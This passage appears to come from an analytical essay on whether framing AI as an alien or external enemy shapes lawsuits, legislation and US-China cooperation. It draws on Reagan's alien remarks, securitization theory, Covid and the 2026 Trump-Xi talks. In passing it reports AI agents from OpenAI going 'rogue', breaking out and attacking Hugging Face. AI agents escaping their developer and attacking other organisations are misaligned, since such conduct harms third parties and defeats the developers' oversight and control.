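After California sued OpenAI, the grammatical subject of headlines changed from the AI agent to the state. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) presents a dispute between a government and a company over the company's conduct. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) keeps the word "rogue" but puts it in quotation marks. Reporters seem to make whoever acted most recently the subject. These are a few headlines out of a very large number, and a proper count might show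 a different pattern.

Officials were more consistent than the headlines.

| Who acted in 2026 | Whom they pursued | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 attorneys general, August | OpenAI | Asked it to preserve records and stop certain tests |
| Alabama, August | OpenAI and its chief executive | Issued a subpoena |
| Philadelphia police, October | Anthropic | Criticized the delay publicly |
| Federal Trade Commission, by October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Demanded documents and testimony |
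| California, November | OpenAI | Sued for penalties and court-ordered changes |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had started its inquiry in the summer. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

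Other state suits against OpenAI concern harm to its users. Florida brought the first in June, and its Attorney General asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. Boone reports that by the time California sued, at least eight states had accused OpenAI of hurting children or deceiving adults with ChatGPT. More states have therefore sued over a product's present harms than over an AI that escaped its developer, which is further evidence that concern about catastrophe has not displaced attention to present harms.

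This evidence does not rule out an effect from the frame. An attorney general cannot sue an AI, so law enforcement would focus on companies however the public imagined AI. The frame could still affect how many voters want such suits, how many officials bring them, and how sympathetic juries are to the companies. Settlements that favour companies could be one sign of such an effect, but the cases are too recent to have produced many.

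### Why the order of events cannot show that a frame caused a law

Experts warned of extinction, the Center for AI Safety helped to write SB 1047, and after that bill was vetoed came SB 53 and its imitators. People who favour alarming language could claim these laws as a success. Their critics could reply that three and a half years of alarm produced mostly duties to publish documents, and that a campaign about corporate conduct would have won more. These events don't show which side is right, because nobody can observe what the same legislatures would have done after a different campaign.

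Too much else happened at the same time to tell whether the extinction warnings affected these laws. ChatGPT came out six months before the extinction statement, and support for regulation among local officials had already risen by 2023. News coverage of suicides, lobbying, a governor's political calculations and the example of other states may all have affected the laws. AB 316 passed during the years of extinction warnings, but Krell gave harm to children as her reason for the bill. Her stated reason is imperfect evidence, since politicians choose reasons they expect to persuade people.

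Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but the attack probably did not lead to the law. The Illinois legislature normally ends its spring session on 31 May, so its members had almost certainly voted before any agent broke out.

The external-threat frame's effect on legislators is also hard to separate from the effect of the danger it describes and the other arguments made with it. Legislators who hear that AI is like an alien usually hear in the same speech that it could kill everyone, that companies are racing to build it and that a bill is ready for their vote. Any of these could explain a yes vote. Comparing states would help only a little, because California, unlike most others, has the AI companies, the campaigners and many of the engineers.

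Researchers could learn more by sending legislators briefings on the same bill, randomly assigning some to receive the alien comparison and others a description of the companies' decisions. They could then compare the two groups' questions in hearings, proposed amendments and votes. Votes would be a better measure than survey answers, but a single vote would not show whether a legislator wanted a strong law or just any law about AI, so the amendments might be the most informative.

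## Shared threats and cooperation between rival states

Governments may hesitate to impose strict rules on their own AI companies if they expect foreign companies to get ahead. Such rules may therefore depend on agreement between rivals, above all the United States and China, and a shared threat is supposed to make that agreement easier. Ronald Reagan had a similar hope during the Cold War, when he repeatedly imagined an attack by extraterrestrials.

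### Reagan, Gorbachev and Halley's Comet

On 19 November 1985, the first day of a summit in Geneva, Reagan replied to a toast by Mikhail Gorbachev over dinner at the Soviet mission. He had just been telling the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that learning that aliens were approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth "would unite all the peoples of the world". The wording comes from an interpreter's memorandum, the US State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985). Reagan then appealed to a common human identity, citing the Bible on everyone being of one blood.

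Gorbachev remembered a blunter version. Smithsonian magazine's *Reagan and Gorbachev Agreed to Pause the Cold War* describes a 2009 interview in which he said Reagan asked him, during a walk with only their interpreters present, whether the Soviets would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. We Are The Mighty quotes Gorbachev's answer, "No doubt about it," and Reagan's reply, "We too."

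Reagan took the idea more seriously than his staff did. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. Greenewald, who collects government records on UFOs, found handwritten notes in which Reagan kept the passage in the speech after his speechwriters tried to remove it. According to Now I Know's *Reagan and Gorbachev’s Green Pact*, his adviser Colin Powell used to mutter, "Here come the little green men."

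Any effect on arms control is much harder to find. The Geneva summit ended without agreement on "Star Wars", Reagan's planned missile defence, as the Macau Daily Times' *1985 Superpowers aim for ‘safer world’* (2022) recalls. The two leaders' talks at Reykjavik in October 1986 failed over the same issue. Reagan offered to share the system, and Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The thought of aliens did not change the fact that a defence against a third party can look to a rival like preparation for an attack.

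The treaty that followed, signed in December 1987, abolished a class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other. The signing came eleven weeks after the UN speech, but the two governments had announced an agreement in principle three days before the speech. The more important step was Gorbachev's decision that February to stop making such a treaty conditional on limits to Star Wars. In a speech in Moscow the same month, he said he would not dispute Reagan's idea about aliens but it was too early to worry about them, and turned to the problems people already had.

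The remark may still have helped two men who distrusted each other's governments get on, and we can't rule out that this mattered. But the idea seems to have accompanied arms control rather than caused it. Both leaders also described the real danger as something people do. In Geneva, Gorbachev told the guests about a cartoon in which Reagan calls across an abyss that he is prepared to go his part of the way, and Gorbachev answers, "Come ahead." He then said, more seriously, that they would stay out of the abyss if both went part of the way. Reagan ended the alien passage of his UN speech by asking, "is not an alien force already among us?" The fuller quotation in flyingpenguin's *Ronald Reagan Speech Suggests Aliens Among Us* makes clear that he meant war.

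Reagan also reminded his hosts in Geneva that the Soviet counterattack at Stalingrad had begun on that date 43 years earlier. The two countries had a real common enemy then, but their alliance broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat, much as Simmel said the Greeks' unity did after the Persian wars.

### Why humanity is hard to defend

The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the theory of securitization, which describes arguments like Sanders's claim that AI is a national emergency. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), written with Jaap de Wilde, they argue that an attempt to securitize an issue succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, since people can ignore a real danger and mobilize against an imaginary one.

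An appeal to protect humanity has no clear audience. There is no world government to grant emergency powers, so each national audience has to accept the argument separately. Buzan and his co-authors also noticed that appeals to protect states and nations have worked much better than appeals to protect humanity, because rivalry with other states strengthens people's sense of who "we" are. Humanity has no such rival. Reagan's aliens were supposed to provide one, but a story about an outsider may not unite people as a real outsider would.

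Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why great powers fail to cooperate against shared threats. "Macrosecuritization" is Buzan and Wæver's term for securitization on a scale larger than the state. Sears argued that it depends on the great powers agreeing that a technology threatens everybody and that governments must restrain it together. In his account, a competing story, that the technology threatens the nation if a rival gets it first, often prevents this agreement.

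Atomic weapons are the clearest case. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. The Americans wanted the controls in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments believed atomic war would be a catastrophe, but each feared being the one without the weapon, and the shared threat did not produce the cooperation expected from the common-enemy effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

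Rival states can nevertheless agree to restrict an industry. Five days before Reagan's UN speech, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Soviet Union also joined. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes. The danger was shared, but it came from identifiable products with no military value, so the second of Sears's stories hardly applied. Advanced AI also comes from identifiable producers, but it has military value, as atomic technology does.

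### A virus that threatened everyone

Covid-19 is the best recent test of how people and states respond to a shared danger. Within countries, many people cooperated at some cost to themselves. In a survey of nearly 50,000 people in 67 countries, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and a large team found that those who identified more strongly with their nation reported keeping more distance from others and supported public health rules more. In an international survey of about 2,500 people, identification with all humanity was also associated with helpful behaviour. Both results are correlations based on self-reported behaviour, but they suggest that national loyalty motivated much of this cooperation. In Wang and Peng's data from China, national identification rose in the first half of 2020 while identification with humanity did not.

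Governments gained from the crisis at first. Political scientists call this a rally effect, a rise in support for leaders when a country faces danger. Damien Bol and colleagues were surveying people in western Europe when governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020, so they could compare responses from before and after. Lockdowns slightly increased trust in the government and support for the party in power. A Dutch study by Dominik Schraff found that trust followed the rising number of infections more than the lockdown itself, which suggests that people rallied more out of anxiety than approval of the policy. In the United States, Gallup recorded a rise in Donald Trump's approval from 44 to 49 percent in March, but it had fallen to 39 percent by early June.

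Cooperation between countries was poor during the pandemic. Trump called the virus the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. The UN Security Council didn't pass a resolution on the pandemic until July 2020 because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 60 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in the summer of 2020, although trade and Hong Kong probably contributed.

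Governments competed for vaccines. By mid-November 2020, they had publicly reserved about 7.5 billion doses, and Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that 51 percent of these would go to rich countries with 14 percent of the world's people. Scientists cooperated better than governments in at least one respect. A Chinese team published the virus's genome in January 2020, which let foreign companies start designing vaccines at once.

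A virus has no aims, so supporters of the external-threat frame could reply that an intelligent enemy would have united people more. Economic models of common enemies partly support this reply. But the pandemic divided countries largely over where the virus came from and who would get the means of protection, and both questions would arise with AI. The White House page for *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) still has a menu link to "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". An escaped AI would certainly have come from a laboratory in a particular country, and other governments would want to know which one.

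### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that describing AI as a race between countries is dangerous in itself. If officials believe they are in a race, they have less patience for deliberation and for talking to the other side, even if no race is under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that a real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and that winning it could give one group a great deal of power over everyone else. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

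Race rhetoric is also a story about an external threat, in this case China or America. A speaker who warns that AI may escape everyone's control and that a rival must not get it first is therefore telling both of Sears's stories, and listeners may hear the warning about the rival more clearly. But fear of a rival can also make people want a treaty, as it did for most of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups.

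The case for cooperation is that neither the US nor the Chinese government would gain from an AI that nobody controls. In Hinton's version, Trump and the Chinese Communist Party both want to remain in charge. The argument requires each side to fear losing control more than it fears being cheated, but neither has to like the other or think of itself as human first.

A simple calculation with invented numbers separates these fears. Suppose an American official counts losing control of AI as a loss of 100 and falling behind a dominant China as a loss of 50. If her country races, the chance of losing control is *p*. A halt removes that danger, but China might cheat and win, with probability *q*. The expected loss is 100*p* from racing and 50*q* from the halt, so she should accept the halt when *q* is less than 2*p*. If *p* is 10 percent, she can tolerate a *q* of up to 20 percent. If a frightening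 warning raises her estimate of *p* to 30 percent, she can tolerate a *q* of up to 60 percent.

Fear of AI can therefore support a treaty, but race rhetoric may undo this effect by making a Chinese victory seem worse and cheating seem more likely. If a leader comes to think that losing to China would also mean a loss of 100, she can tolerate only a 30 percent chance of cheating, even after the warning. Inspections that lower *q*, the chance of cheating, help whatever she believes about either danger. The model leaves out the possibility that China would cheat and then lose control of its AI, which would make a halt without inspections even less attractive.

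There is similar suspicion on the Chinese side, where Dixian Siwei read Pachocki's call for a slowdown as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

### What the two governments wrote down in September 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation of AI before the visit. Both governments published lists of results afterward. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents as the seventh of its eight items.

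The American text is almost the same, except that it replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The two versions also give different timing for the next meeting, "by" November in the American one and "in" November in the Chinese one.

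Neither text limits what a state or a company may build. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, saw "no specific new AI developments" in the summit. Trump said of regulating advanced AI that he would "leave it exactly where it is". He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He agreed to the dialogue anyway, which is some evidence against the theory that states must see a common enemy before they cooperate. He may have agreed more to improve relations in general than because of AI.

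News reports compared the incident channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the hotline did not limit any weapons. Within two months, they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A modest channel can therefore come before a binding rule, although it does not guarantee one.

An incident channel could also make duties on developers necessary. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company instead, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing. For the channel to be useful, each state would have to require its laboratories to monitor their systems and report incidents quickly, a requirement that neither list contains.

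### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

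China's published account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. It attributes to Xi alone the view that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It says the two sides agreed on an action plan for their relationship as a whole. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement.

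| Subject | Where it appears | What it asks of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Both governments' written lists | To meet and exchange views |
| Incident channel, September | Both governments' written lists | To set one up, with no date |
| Human control of AI, November | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account | To communicate and coordinate |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | To launch no major operation without a human |

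Bessent's version would be the most demanding of these commitments if both sides kept to it. But "major" is undefined, and neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that agreement in their written accounts, which puts it more firmly on record than the newer, broader one. Both agreements apply to armed forces, so a company could train any model it liked without violating either.

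Trump also spoke of guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not discuss how to define it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned on the day of the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

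### An enemy or a system to control

None of these statements describes AI as a common enemy. The September lists refer to risks, benefits and incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi spoke in Washington of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse requires a human user, and an incident happens to a system that somebody operates. Bessent came closest to treating AI as an agent when he spoke of "military decisions that SI makes", but he went on to say what states should not allow it to do.

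In the fourth item of China's September list, the two presidents remember that their countries were allies in the Second World War. Whoever drafted the list evidently thought an old shared enemy was worth mentioning for the sake of good relations, but put AI in a separate item and described it in the language of risk management.

The public record of these talks therefore offers little support for the claim that rivals cooperate once they see AI as an invader. It can't refute the claim either, since the leaders may have spoken differently in private, as Reagan did, and a stronger sense of a common enemy might have produced a stronger agreement. Officials have dropped the image of AI as an alien, but their phrase "human control" doesn't shift the focus to developers. It doesn't specify whose control is meant, and a laboratory that answers to nobody is still under the control of humans.

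### The price of protection

In the same interview, Bessent also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In this argument, the outside threat is a rival's AI, and the American companies that would be held responsible under a developer frame become the country's protectors.

In a 1985 essay comparing states to protection rackets, the sociologist Charles Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who produces "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". An AI company that sells defences against AI may fit this definition, depending on how much of the danger it creates. Its customers are partly paying for protection from the company's own work if its research and its competition with other companies give criminals capable models sooner, but not if criminals would have equally capable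 models without it.

A government that depends on a company for protection may excuse it from ordinary duties. During the pandemic, the United States used the PREP Act, a law for public health emergencies, to shield vaccine makers from most lawsuits over injuries. In 1957, Congress had similarly capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. There were good reasons in both cases. The vaccines saved many lives, and injured people could apply to a compensation fund. A legislature that wants AI companies to build defences quickly could limit their liability in the same way.

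Danger can also give governments power over companies. Tilly's rulers often had to grant rights and representation to the subjects whose money they needed for war, which sometimes gave those subjects some control over them. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. This duty was binding, and it rested on the claim that AI mattered to national security. Because Biden had imposed it by executive order, Trump could revoke the order without a vote in Congress, and he did so on his first day back in office.
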